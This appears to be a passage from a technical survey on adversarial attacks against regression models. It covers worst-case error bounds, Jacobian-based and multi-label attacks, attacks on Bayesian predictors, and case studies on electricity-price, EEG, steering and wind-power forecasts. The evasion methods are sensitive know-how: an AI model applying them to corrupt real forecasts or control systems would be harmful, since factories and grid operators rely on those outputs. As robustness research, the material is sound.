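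The reachable outputs can skip a target if the model's output jumps or if the allowed inputs are not connected. A decision tree's output jumps because it is constant within each region of inputs. Some inputs, such as a number of rooms or a stored pixel value, change only in whole steps, so the allowed inputs are not connected and the reachable outputs are separate points.

### A linear example

Suppose a linear regressor has the weights (2, −1, 0.5) and predicts 5.0 for an input whose true value is 4.7. The attacker has an L∞ budget of 0.1. The attacker can raise the output most by adding 0.1 to the first and third input values and subtracting 0.1 from the second, which adds 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35 to the prediction. The opposite changes subtract 0.35. The attacker can therefore move the prediction anywhere from 4.65 to 5.35, and the largest error is 0.65, at the upper end.

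For any linear regressor with weights w and any norm, the ends are f(x) ± ε‖w‖_*, where ‖w‖_* is the dual norm of the weights. The largest error is:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}|f(x+\delta)-y|=|f(x)-y|+\varepsilon\,\|w\|_*$$

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove this by writing the change in the output as a number c. The dual norm limits c to values between −ε‖w‖_* and ε‖w‖_*, and the attacker can reach either limit. The new error is |f(x) − y + c|, which is largest when c is at the limit with the same sign as the original error. If the original error is zero, both limits increase the error equally, as *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) also finds. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) states the identity for a general norm. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally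 robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, average the square of this largest error over the training data to get the loss that adversarial training minimises for a linear regressor.

In the example, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, 3.5. Reaching a value t takes a perturbation of size |t − f(x)| / 3.5:

| Goal | Output | L∞ size needed | Within the budget of 0.1? |
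|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 5.35 | 0.1 | yes |
| Error of at least 0.6 | 5.30 | 0.086 | yes |
| Push down as far as possible | 4.65 | 0.1 | yes |
| Output between 5.10 and 5.25 | 5.10 | 0.029 | yes |
| Output 4.8 | 4.80 | 0.057 | yes |
| Output 6.0 | 6.00 | 0.286 | no |

The downward push succeeds as a directional attack, but it improves the prediction, reducing the error from 0.3 to 0.05. To land between 5.10 and 5.25, the attacker must not use the whole budget in the best upward direction, because that would raise the output to 5.35. The penalty used by Heinrich and colleagues prevents most of this overshoot. If the penalty is the squared distance from the range and the error is also squared, the best output with a penalty weight of 1,000 is about 5.2506, which is slightly above the range because any finite weight allows some trade-off between the two terms.

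The norm changes the width of the interval. An L2 budget of 0.1 gives 4.77 to 5.23. An L1 budget of 0.1 gives 4.80 to 5.20, and the attacker reaches the ends by changing only the first input value. If each input value can change by exactly 0.1 or not at all, the ends are again 4.65 and 5.35, but only 15 outputs are reachable, spaced 0.05 apart, so the attacker can produce 4.80 but not 4.83.

An accurate regressor can still have a wide interval of outputs that an attacker can reach. Ribeiro and Schön describe a model with m inputs, each weakly related to the true value, in which every weight is 1/√m. The mean squared error on ordinary inputs is 1/m, but the absolute weights add up to √m. With 10,000 inputs, the typical error is 0.01, and an L∞ perturbation of size ε can shift the output by up to 100ε. The shift grows with m partly because ε stays fixed while the individual inputs shrink. With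 10,000 inputs, each has a standard deviation of only about 0.014. But even perturbing each input by a tenth of its standard deviation can shift the output by 0.14, or 14 times the typical error.

### A tolerance brings the boundaries back

A tolerance around the true value sorts outputs into three classes. Outputs from y − θ to y + θ are acceptable, and the rest are either too low or too high. Attacking the regressor is then the same problem as attacking a classifier with one right class and two wrong ones, and each wrong class has a margin:

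$$m_{\text{high}}(x)=(y+\theta)-f(x),\qquad m_{\text{low}}(x)=f(x)-(y-\theta)$$

With θ = 0.6, the acceptable outputs in the linear example run from 4.1 to 5.3. The prediction is 0.3 below the upper limit and 0.9 above the lower one, and dividing these margins by 3.5 gives distances of 0.086 and 0.257. The smallest perturbation that causes an unacceptable error is therefore 0.086, so a non-targeted attack again amounts to a targeted attack on the easiest target.

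Methods for testing classifiers also apply to regressors, where they take much less work. Testing a classifier against every wrong class takes one search per class, but testing a regressor takes only two, one to raise the output and one to lower it. Similarly, a certificate needs only an upper bound on u and a lower bound on ℓ.

The tolerance θ depends on the application, since a steering error that is harmless in a car park may be dangerous on a motorway. A small change in θ can also change whether an attack counts as a success. With the budget of 0.1, the attack in the example succeeds at θ = 0.6 and fails at θ = 0.7. Testers can avoid depending on one value of θ by recording the largest error the attack causes on each input. The attack success rate at any θ is then the share of inputs whose largest error is at least θ.

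### Finding the ends in a neural network

For a neural network, finding ℓ and u is a non-convex problem, and Ruan and colleagues note that ordinary gradient methods may miss the true optimum. A search that stops early gives an interval that is too narrow. The attacker can reach every value inside that interval and possibly some outside it.

To find the lower end of the interval, Ruan and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant K, a number such that the output never changes by more than K times the distance the input moves. Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1, K is 2, and the output is 1.0 at an input of 0 and 1.4 at an input of 1. The output can fall by at most 2 per unit from either end, so it can't go below 0.2, which it could reach only at an input of 0.4. The algorithm evaluates the network there. If the output is 0.9, the same calculation on both sides of 0.4 raises the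 lower bound to 0.55, so the true minimum is between 0.55 and 0.9. The algorithm repeats this until the gap between the two bounds is small enough.

When the attacker may change several input values, the method runs one such search inside another. Each additional value multiplies the work, so the method suits attacks on a few values better than attacks on whole images.

### Which value should the error refer to?

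An attacker often doesn't know the true value y, which a tester would have from labelled data. For a forecast, the true value isn't known yet. Balda and colleagues give the example of a model that colours black-and-white pictures, where the true colours are generally unknown. Attackers usually use the model's own prediction, f(x), in place of y.

The substitution changes the measured error by at most |f(x) − y|, the error before the attack. In the linear example, the largest deviation from the model's own prediction is 0.35 and the largest error is 0.65, a difference of 0.3. The two measures nearly agree for an accurate model, but the difference can still decide whether an attack counts as a success. With a tolerance of 0.6, the attack succeeds if the tolerance is around the true value but fails if it is around the prediction of 5.0, because moving the output to 4.4 or 5.6 takes a perturbation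 of 0.171, which is larger than the attack allows.

Substituting the model's prediction for the true value can also make a more accurate output count as a successful attack. Meng and colleagues state their goal in terms of the true value, but use the prediction in the loss and the attack success rate. In the linear example, an attack meant to lower the output by 0.3 succeeds when the output reaches 4.7, which is the true value.

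Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, prefer a third reference, the average true value for inputs like x. Individual observations differ from that average by random noise, which even a perfect model can't predict. They show that switching from the average to the observed value raises the expected worst-case absolute error by no more than the average size of the noise. For squared error, they also consider the sum of the ordinary error and the worst-case deviation from the model's own prediction. This sum, minus the noise variance, is within constant factors of the worst-case error measured from the average. The choice of reference therefore matters for judging a single attack against a threshold, but less for judging whether a training method makes a regressor robust.

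All these measures keep the reference fixed while the input changes. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* acknowledges that this is not strictly correct, because a perturbation may also change the true value. Suppose the true value follows a linear rule with weights v. The largest error is then:

$$|f(x)-y|+\varepsilon\,\|w-v\|_*$$

If v is (2, −0.8, 0), the largest error in the linear example is 0.37, compared with 0.65 when the true value is fixed. Most of the change in the output is then a correct response to the changed input. This correction does not apply when the attacker falsifies a measurement. A false temperature reading does not change the weather or the demand for electricity, so y stays the same.

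### When the gradient starts at zero

Substituting the model's own prediction for the true value creates a problem for gradient attacks. The squared error becomes (f(x + δ) − f(x))², and its gradient is:

$$2\,\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)\,\nabla_x f(x+\delta)$$

At δ = 0 the first factor is zero, so the whole gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started, as Balda and colleagues point out. The gradient is exactly zero because the attack starts at the point where the substituted error is smallest. Absolute error does not help, since it has a kink at that point and common software sets the gradient there to zero. Saturated probabilities in a classifier have a similar effect, but there the cause is rounding.

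The problem disappears when the attacker knows the true value and the prediction differs from it. This may be why Heinrich and colleagues, who used true values, saw no significant benefit from random starts in preliminary tests.

Balda and colleagues avoid the flat point by starting from a random perturbation. In the linear example, the attack ends at 5.35 if the random start raises the output slightly and at 4.65 if it lowers it, because the gradient then pushes the output further in the same direction. The two outcomes are equally likely and equally far from the original prediction, but their errors relative to the true value are 0.65 and 0.05. Repeating the attack is likely to cover both directions, since the probability that ten random starts all go the same way is 1 in 512.

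In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) instead add a little random noise to the substituted value. With one output, the direction of the attack is again random, because the attack pushes the output down if the noise puts the supposed true value slightly above the prediction, and up if the noise puts it below.

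The attacker can also optimise the output directly instead of the error, once upward and once downward, as in the directional attacks of Chen and colleagues. The gradient is then ∇f(x), which is zero only if the model is flat at x. The loss that Meng and colleagues use also has a useful gradient from the first step until the output has risen by t, because it equals the amount by which the output still falls short of f(x) + t.

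For a single output, the best remedy is to optimise the output directly, once upwards and once downwards. The search does not rely on chance or need the true value. The two runs also estimate both ends of the reachable interval, from which a tester can work out the result for all five goals. With several outputs, there are more directions than up and down, so two runs are not enough.

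## What changes when the output is a vector?

A network that colours black-and-white photographs outputs several numbers for every pixel. An attacker can push such an output in many directions, and the same budget may move it much farther in one direction than in another. The Jacobian J, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input, describes these differences. It has a row for each output and a column for each input value. For a small perturbation:

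$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+J\delta$$

For a linear regressor with one output, J is the row of weights. In a neural network, J varies with the input, so the approximation gets worse as δ grows.

### The largest error

Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, measure the error as the L2 distance between the outputs before and after the attack. With the approximation above, the largest error within a budget is:

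$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\|J\delta\|_2=\varepsilon\,\|J\|_{p\to 2}$$

The last factor is an operator norm, the largest L2 change in the output that an input change of size one can cause. With a single output, it equals the dual norm of the weights. How hard it is to compute depends on the norm that limits the perturbation.

Under an L2 budget of ε, the attacker causes the largest error by perturbing the input along the direction that the Jacobian J stretches most. The stretch factor in that direction is J's largest singular value, σ₁, so the error is εσ₁. Suppose a model has two inputs and two outputs, and J = diag(3, 0.5). The first input then changes only the first output, at a rate of 3, and the second input changes only the second output, at a rate of 0.5. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker changes the first input by 0.1 and gets an error of 0.3. Raising and lowering the input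 work equally well because the error is measured from the model's own prediction.

Under an L1 budget, the attacker puts the whole change into the input value whose column in the Jacobian J has the largest L2 norm. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) applies the same column norms to networks that stand in for simulations of heat and coolant flow in nuclear reactors. A model is easy to disrupt through a few inputs if a few columns have much larger norms than the rest.

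With several outputs and an L∞ budget, finding the best perturbation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of inputs. At least one optimal perturbation changes every input value by the full ε, so the attacker only has to choose the signs. The sign of each weight determines this choice when there is one output, but with several outputs, the best sign for one input depends on the signs chosen for the others, because their effects on the outputs can reinforce or cancel each other.

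In a longer paper from the same year, Balda and colleagues propose a quick approximation. It takes the columns from longest to shortest and gives each the sign that makes the running sum longest. This can miss the best combination of signs. Suppose the columns are (6, 0), (1, 5) and (3, −4), and ε is 0.1. The quick method makes all three signs positive, which gives an error of 1.005, but reversing the second sign raises it to 1.204.

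A method based on semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation over matrices, always reaches at least 2/π of the largest possible squared error, or about 80% of the largest error. *Approximation algorithms for noncommutative CSPs* (2023) credits the method to Nesterov. *Tight Hardness of the Non-commutative Grothendieck Problem* (2014) proves that guaranteeing any larger share is NP-hard. This limit applies to the worst possible matrices, so an attack may do better on an actual network. According to Balda and colleagues, the computation required for semidefinite programming grows with the sixth power of the number of inputs, which rules it out for most images.

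### Finding the direction without storing J

Even the L2 solution is impractical if it requires the whole matrix. A 680-by-480 colour picture has 979,200 values, so the Jacobian of a network that outputs a picture of the same size has nearly a trillion entries. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) avoids storing a matrix of roughly 30 terabytes by using the power method. The method starts from a random direction, multiplies it by J and then by the transpose Jᵀ, rescales the result and repeats. A network can compute both products without storing J. Without the rescaling, one round in the two-input example turns (1, 1) into (9, 0.25), and a second gives (81, 0.0625), which points almost exactly along the first input.

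PGD behaves much like the power method here. At a random starting perturbation δ, the gradient of the squared change in the output is 2JᵀJδ, and computing it amounts to one round of the power method. The gradient vanishes at δ = 0, as it does with one output. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) found that perturbations from iterative attacks align strongly with the top singular directions, while a single gradient step generally approximates those directions poorly.

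If the attacker knows the true output, the first gradient is 2Jᵀe, where e is the error before the attack. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) shows that this gradient points along the top direction only if e lies mainly in the corresponding output direction. Suppose e is (0.01, 0.1) in the two-output example. The gradient is then proportional to (0.03, 0.05), and a step of length 0.1 along it raises the size of the error to 0.22, while a step of the same length along the first input raises it to 0.33.

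### Autoencoders and colouring networks

Balda and colleagues tested their attacks on autoencoders for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on a network that colours photographs. An autoencoder compresses its input and reconstructs it, so the correct output is the input. For each network, they averaged the results over 20 images and compared the attacks with random noise of the same size. They reported the peak signal-to-noise ratio of the output, a measure of image quality that drops by 10 decibels when the mean squared error increases tenfold.

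The colouring network was by far the easiest to disrupt. Recomputing the linear approximation at each of several small steps, rather than only once, lowered the ratio by more than 10 decibels. On the MNIST autoencoder, the one-step attack based on J was competitive even with many-step attacks. In one example, this autoencoder removed random noise from a digit but not the adversarial perturbation. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder withstood changes to a single pixel, but changing 100 of the 1,024 pixels damaged its output much more than random changes to the same number of pixels.

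Balda and colleagues conclude that autoencoders are somewhat robust and that other regression networks may not be, but one network per task and 20 images are weak evidence for a general difference. The autoencoders may also be less robust than they appeared. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (2025) argues that singular values close to zero inside an autoencoder can suppress the gradients an attack relies on, so the search stops well short of the worst perturbation.

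### Reaching a chosen output

A targeted attacker wants the output to shift by a particular vector d. Under the linear approximation, the minimum-norm form of this problem is:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad J\delta=d$$

There are usually many solutions, because a model with more inputs than outputs has input changes that leave the output alone. If the rows of J are linearly independent, the smallest solution and its squared size are:

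$$\delta^*=J^{\mathsf T}(JJ^{\mathsf T})^{-1}d,\qquad \|\delta^*\|_2^2=d^{\mathsf T}(JJ^{\mathsf T})^{-1}d$$

The matrix that multiplies d in the first formula is the pseudo-inverse of J. The solution it gives, δ*, is the smallest one. Any other solution has the form δ* + n, where n is nonzero. Both solutions produce d, so Jn is zero, which means n is perpendicular to every row of J. Since δ* is a linear combination of those rows, n is also perpendicular to δ*, and adding it makes the perturbation longer.

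Singular values show where the cost comes from. If uᵢ is the output direction that belongs to the singular value σᵢ, the squared cost is:

$$\|\delta^*\|_2^2=\sum_i\frac{(u_i\cdot d)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

The attacker splits the desired output shift into components along the Jacobian's singular output directions. The size of the input perturbation needed for a given shift along each direction is inversely proportional to that direction's singular value. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes the same structure in classifiers, where targeted perturbations are combinations of the singular input directions of the logit Jacobian.

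In the two-output example, an L2 budget of 0.1 lets the attacker produce any shift inside an ellipse with half-axes of 0.3 and 0.05:

| Wanted shift d | Smallest perturbation | L2 size | Within the budget of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | yes |
| (0.15, 0.02) | (0.05, 0.04) | 0.064 | yes |
| (0, 0.05) | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 | yes |
| (0.3, 0.05) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.141 | no |
| (0, 0.2) | (0, 0.4) | 0.4 | no |

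The shift (0, 0.2) is smaller than the largest error of 0.3 but needs four times the budget. With several outputs, a small targeted shift can therefore be much harder to achieve than a larger error. This cannot happen for a continuous regressor with one output, because its reachable outputs fill an interval. With two outputs, the same is true only along a single direction.

The shift (0.3, 0.05) fails for a different reason. The attacker can raise the first output by 0.3 or the second by 0.05, but not both, because either change uses the whole budget. A tester who measured the interval for each output separately would get a rectangle and wrongly count its corners as reachable. Under an L∞ budget of 0.1, the rectangle would be correct in this example, because the attacker can change both inputs by 0.1 at once.

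Under the linear approximation, sometimes no perturbation produces d. If J were diag(3, 0), for example, no perturbation would change the second output. The MNIST autoencoder in the experiments above compresses 784 pixel values by 96%, which leaves about 31 numbers. Near any input, its output can shift in at most about 31 independent directions, so a small input change can produce almost no randomly chosen target picture exactly. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) uses this effect for defence by placing a filter in front of a classifier. The attacker needs a larger input change in directions that the filter weakens and cannot use directions that it removes completely. A different attack may still work through the remaining directions.

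Under an L∞ budget, the targeted attack is also easier to compute than the non-targeted one. Finding the smallest perturbation that produces a given d means minimising a convex function, and the problem is a linear program that standard solvers handle efficiently. Finding the largest error is NP-hard because it requires maximising a convex function.

An attacker may also accept an approximate shift. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), a neuroscience paper, uses PGD to change pictures so that a model of brain activity responds in a chosen way. The loss rewards a set amount of movement along one output direction and heavily penalises movement in other directions beyond a limit. In the two-output example, raising the first output by 0.15 while keeping the second within 0.02 of its original value requires a perturbation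 of size 0.05, compared with 0.064 for the exact shift (0.15, 0.02).

### Classifiers with several labels

The same algebra applies to a classifier's logits, and it is most useful when the labels are not mutually exclusive. A multi-label classifier decides separately whether a picture contains each object, such as a person, a car or a dog. A non-targeted attack only has to make one of these labels wrong, while a targeted attack has to make all of them match the attacker's chosen list. This is difficult because a change that turns one label on may turn another off.

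Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *JMA*, built an attack for this case, the Jacobian-induced Mahalanobis distance attack. The target is now a region of logit vectors, and the attack looks for the point in it that is cheapest to reach:

$$\min_{d}\ d^{\mathsf T}(JJ^{\mathsf T})^{-1}d\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x)+d\ \text{lying in the target region}$$

A Mahalanobis distance weights some directions more heavily than others. The conditions that define the region are linear in d, so Tondi and colleagues can reduce the problem to non-negative least squares, which has fast solvers. If the resulting perturbation misses the region because the network is not linear, the attack takes a small step along it and recomputes J. Once the attack succeeds, a binary search shortens the perturbation.

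The point in the target region nearest to the original output is often not the one that needs the smallest input perturbation. Suppose J is diag(3, 0.5) again and the target region starts where the two outputs have risen by a total of 0.2. The nearest point in the output space is a shift of (0.1, 0.1), which needs a perturbation of size 0.203. A shift of about (0.195, 0.005) is longer but needs a perturbation of only 0.066.

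The main experiments tested the attack on 200 images from VOC2012, a set of photographs with 20 possible labels. The targets were random combinations of labels, and an attack counted as successful only if all 20 labels matched the target. It succeeded on 95% of images when it had to change 5 labels, nearly 90% when it had to change 10, and 26% when it had to change all 20. In one case, it removed the label "car" from a photograph of a car and added nine others, including "person", "cow" and "potted plant". A multi-label version of the Carlini–Wagner attack did about 5 percentage points worse with 5 labels and never succeeded with 20. On three other networks, and on two data sets with about 80 labels, the new attack changed 10 labels on every image.

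Tondi and colleagues also attacked classifiers that give each class a codeword of +1s and −1s and choose the class whose codeword best matches the outputs. Designers had proposed such codes as a defence, because an attacker must change many outputs together. On traffic signs, their attack reached the target class on 98% of images in about 29 iterations. An attack designed for these codes reached it on 93% and needed more than 1,000 iterations.

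For ordinary classifiers, the benefit is mostly speed. In *JMA*, an earlier version of the paper, Tondi, Guo and Barni (2024) report that their attack succeeded on 98% of traffic signs and took 2.5 seconds per sign, while the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 82% and took about half an hour per sign. Carlini and Wagner reached every target in their own tests, so the comparison may have used poor settings for their method. The faster attack also changed the images more, with about five times the average squared error, although each average covers only the images on which that attack succeeded.

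The method relies on J having independent rows. Tondi and colleagues found that the rows were always independent during the first few iterations but occasionally were not in later ones, and the attack then failed.

### When the target is a distribution

Some regressors output a probability distribution instead of a single value. A Bayesian model does this by averaging over all the parameter values that fit its training data, and the spread of the distribution shows how uncertain the prediction is. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) describes two attacks on such models. The first moves a summary of the distribution, such as its mean, towards a chosen value. The second moves the whole distribution towards a chosen one by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Both attacks estimate their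 gradients from random samples, so they also work on models whose distributions have no formula.

The mean of a Bayesian linear regressor moves like the output of an ordinary linear regressor that uses the average weights, so the means an attacker can reach form an interval. A normal distribution has a variance as well as a mean, so steering all of it is a problem with two outputs, and they can differ greatly in how easily they move. If the noise in the data has a known variance σ², the variance of the prediction is:

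$$x^{\mathsf T}\Lambda^{-1}x+\sigma^2$$

The matrix Λ grows with the amount of training data. With plenty of data, the first term of the variance is close to zero, and the attacker cannot change the second. The attacker can therefore barely change the variance, as with the second output in the ellipse example.

In experiments with artificial data, Arce and colleagues got results consistent with this when they tried to quadruple the variance without moving the mean. With 1,000 data points and two unrelated inputs, a budget of 2 did not change the variance, even though each input had a standard deviation of only 1. When the two inputs were almost perfectly correlated, the same budget raised the variance but also moved the mean. With ten data points, the attack could also raise the variance, mostly by moving the input away from the training data.

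They then tested both attacks on three real data sets, again with Bayesian linear regression. The first attack's target was twice the average value in the training data. The second attack's target was a normal distribution with twice the mean and four times the variance of the original prediction. The table gives the root-mean-square distance between the predicted mean and its target, and the average divergence from the target distribution, for three L2 budgets.

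| Data set | Distance of mean: 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Divergence: 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 | 20.02 | 11.31 | 8.41 |
| Heating load | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 | 31.51 | 24.44 | 15.84 |
| California housing | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.025 | 4.00 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

On the California housing data, a budget of 0.2 brought the mean most of the way to its target, and a budget of 0.5 brought it almost exactly there. The divergence stopped falling after 0.2 and rose slightly at 0.5. This rise must come from the search or from random variation, since a larger budget allows every attack that a smaller one does. The attacker could therefore set the mean almost at will, but matched the whole distribution less closely.

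A Bayesian neural network trained on the wine data was also vulnerable to the second attack. For one wine, the network originally predicted almost no chance of a quality score above 7.5. After a perturbation of size 0.7, it predicted a chance above 90%.

Arce and colleagues also attacked a Bayesian classifier trained on handwritten digits, where the target was a full set of class probabilities. Users may rely on such a model's uncertainty to reject inputs that are not digits. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the attack could make the model highly uncertain about real digits, but making it confident about pictures of letters was harder.

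## What have attacks on working regressors shown?

Kortmann and Cramer attacked a network that forecasts electricity prices for a factory and found that a larger forecast error does not always do more harm. The network predicts the next day's 24 hourly prices on the German market from the previous day's prices and from forecasts of demand, solar power and wind power. A scheduling program then sets the factory's electricity use for each hour to minimize the forecast cost. The factory can store three hours' worth of its product, so it can produce more when electricity is cheap and less when it is expensive.

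The non-targeted attack pushed the 24 prices as far as possible from the original forecast. For the targeted attack, Kortmann and Cramer chose a mirrored price profile. If f_h(x) is the forecast for hour h and μ is the day's average, the target for that hour is:

$$t_h=\mu-3\,\big(f_h(x)-\mu\big)$$

An hour that was 10 euros above the average should end up 30 euros below it, so that expensive hours look cheap and vice versa. Both attacks minimised or maximised a squared error with ten gradient steps under an L∞ budget of up to 0.5, where 1 is roughly one standard deviation of an input. Kortmann and Cramer also removed changes that would give the attack away, such as solar power at night. They judged from plots that a person could overlook changes within a budget of 0.1.

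The non-targeted attack moved the forecast two to three times as far from the original as the mirror attack did, in both squared and absolute error, but the mirror attack cost the factory more. With a budget of 0.5, the mirror attack wiped out all the savings the most flexible version of the factory had made by following prices. Under the non-targeted attack, every version kept more than 70% of its savings.

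### Why the smaller error cost more

To see why, suppose a factory must use 2 megawatt-hours over two hours, with between 0.5 and 1.5 in each, and the true prices in those hours are 40 and 80 euros.

| Forecast prices | Schedule the factory chooses | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 80 (no attack) | 1.5, then 0.5 | €100 |
| 140 and 180 (both shifted by 100) | 1.5, then 0.5 | €100 |
| 120 and 0 (mirror target) | 0.5, then 1.5 | €140 |

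Using a steady 1 megawatt-hour each hour would cost the factory €120. The shifted forecast does no damage, even though it is off by €100 in both hours. The mirrored forecast has smaller errors, €80 in both hours, but makes the factory worse off than if it had ignored prices.

Adding the same amount to every price doesn't change which schedule is cheapest. The factory has to make a fixed amount each day, so total consumption is the same for every schedule and all their costs rise equally. Reversing the order of the prices does change which schedule is cheapest. The non-targeted attack tended to shift the whole day's predicted prices up or down, probably because the network's 24 outputs are easiest to move together.

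Kortmann and Cramer explain the result slightly differently, noting that rescaling all prices leaves the best schedule unchanged. That is true, but a shift adds to the prices instead of multiplying them, and is harmless only because production is fixed. Even then, this is only approximately true for factories that lose efficiency when they change their output, because their total consumption depends on the schedule.

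Small changes to the order may not matter either. The scheduling problem is a linear program, and its best solution lies at a corner of the set of allowed schedules. Prices can change somewhat before a different corner becomes cheaper. This helps explain why the factories kept about 90% of their financial advantage at budgets of 0.1 or less. The same was true of models of four real industrial processes that use electricity to drive a chemical reaction. The table gives their savings in November 2024 and the extra cost under the mirror attack.

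| Process | Savings without attack | Extra cost, budget 0.1 | Extra cost, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine and alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen from water | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

With the larger budget, the aluminium plant lost more than it had saved, so it would have done better to run steadily. In summer, solar power shapes the daily prices so strongly that they were hard to reverse, and some savings remained even at a budget of 0.5.

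The 90% figure is reassuring only about this attack. The mirror profile is a guess at what would hurt the factory, and ten gradient steps may not get as close to it as possible. A stronger attacker could search directly for the input change that most raises the factory's real cost. Kortmann and Cramer recommend building the scheduling problem into future attacks. But their attacker could see the network's parameters, which a real attacker often could not.

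### Brain signals and steering angles

Two early studies had already made regressors miss by large amounts. In their tests on brain signals, Meng and colleagues set out to raise estimates of drowsiness and reaction time by at least t = 0.2. They adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack by replacing its margin with the shortfall from that goal:

$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|_2+c\cdot\max\{\,f(x)+t-f(x'),\;0\,\}$$

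A binary search sets c, as in the original. The second attack lowers the same shortfall with repeated sign steps and clips the perturbation to an L∞ budget. The table shows the results for a small neural network that estimated drowsiness and was trained and tested on the same people.

| Perturbation | Mean output | Success rate | Mean L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.372 | – | – |
| Carlini–Wagner version | 0.572 | 99.94% | 0.59 |
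| Sign-step version | 0.617 | 99.54% | 1.73 |
| Random noise | 0.372 | 0% | 1.87 |

The first attack raised the average output by almost exactly 0.2, because its objective penalizes larger perturbations and doesn't reward any further increase. The second overshot and needed a perturbation nearly three times as large, but it was much quicker to compute. Random noise of a similar size did nothing, because its effects on the output mostly cancel out.

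Perturbations made for the neural network also raised the outputs of a linear model trained on the same task, and perturbations made for the linear model raised the neural network's outputs, though the effect was weaker than on the original model. This is consistent with a directional attack needing only to move the second model's output in the same direction, whereas a targeted attack on a classifier has to make the second model choose the same class out of many.

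Machiraju and Balasubramanian attacked two steering networks with fog. They trained an image generator to turn sunny road scenes into foggy ones, and set the required change in steering angle to 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees). To isolate the effect of this requirement, they compared the angles predicted under the attacking fog and under ordinary generated fog. These differed by an average of 0.58 to 1.31 radians, depending on the generator and the steering network.

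The part of the training that made the images look like real fog constrained the attack in place of a norm. The balance between realism and steering error was delicate. When the researchers set the required change to zero, the generator kept increasing the steering error and the images deteriorated badly. At the settings they chose, ten volunteers judged about half of the images realistic. Measured by average squared difference, the attacking fog was typically about as far from the sunny original as ordinary generated fog, but it was clearly farther for one combination of generator and steering network. The main assumption is that a human driver would steer the same way in the sunny and foggy images, which might not hold in very thick fog.

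### Why a success rate is not enough

A success rate suits the attack by Meng and colleagues because they sought a minimum rise, which either happens or does not. It is much less suitable when the attacker wants a specific value. An attack on a classifier either produces the target class or fails, but an attack on a regressor can move the prediction only part of the way to its target. It can also miss the target and still make the prediction badly wrong, or hit the target and do no harm.

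Heinrich and colleagues ran into this problem with wind power forecasts and proposed a score with two parts. Let e(a, b) be the root-mean-square difference between two forecasts, f the original forecast, f′ the attacked one, y the true values and t the attacker's target. The first part measures how much accuracy the model keeps, and the second measures how well it resists being pulled towards the target:

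$$P=\min\Big\{1,\ \exp\Big(1-\frac{e(f',y)}{e(f,y)}\Big)\Big\}\qquad D=\min\Big\{1,\ \exp\Big(1-\frac{e(f,t)}{e(f',t)}\Big)\Big\}$$

P and D both range from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (unaffected). For a semi-targeted attack, D is based on how far the forecast lies outside the chosen range. The total score is the harmonic mean, 2PD/(P + D), which is low whenever either P or D is low.

The earlier linear example, with a prediction of 5.0, a true value of 4.7 and reachable outputs from 4.65 to 5.35, shows how the score behaves:

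| Target | Attacked output | Error before and after | P | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 5.35 | 0.3, 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.3, 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A success rate would count the first attack as a failure, even though it more than doubled the error. The score gives partial credit on both counts, but it gives the worst possible total in the last row, where the attack improved the prediction. For someone who only cares about accuracy, P alone is the relevant measure.

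Both parts are ratios, which can mislead when models differ in accuracy. If an attack raises an excellent model's error from 0.5% to 1.5%, P is 0.14. If an attack raises a poor model's error from 12% to 18%, P is 0.61, although the increase in error is six times as large. Reporting the errors next to the score avoids this.

### Two kinds of wind forecast

Heinrich and colleagues applied the score to two kinds of model that forecast the next eight hours. The first predicts the output of a single wind farm from its recent output and a short series of predicted wind speeds. They trained one for each of ten Australian farms. The second predicts the wind power output of all of Germany from maps of predicted wind speed with 8,500 grid points. The attacker could change each wind speed by up to 0.15 standard deviations, or about half a metre per second, and ran PGD for 100 steps. The table gives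 the error as a percentage of installed capacity.

| Model | Training | No attack | Random noise | Non-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single farms | ordinary | 12.90 | 13.01 | 15.30 |
| Single farms | adversarial | 13.24 | 13.29 | 14.99 |
| Germany | ordinary | 5.24 | 5.22 | 46.18 |
| Germany | adversarial | 6.22 | 6.21 | 7.77 |

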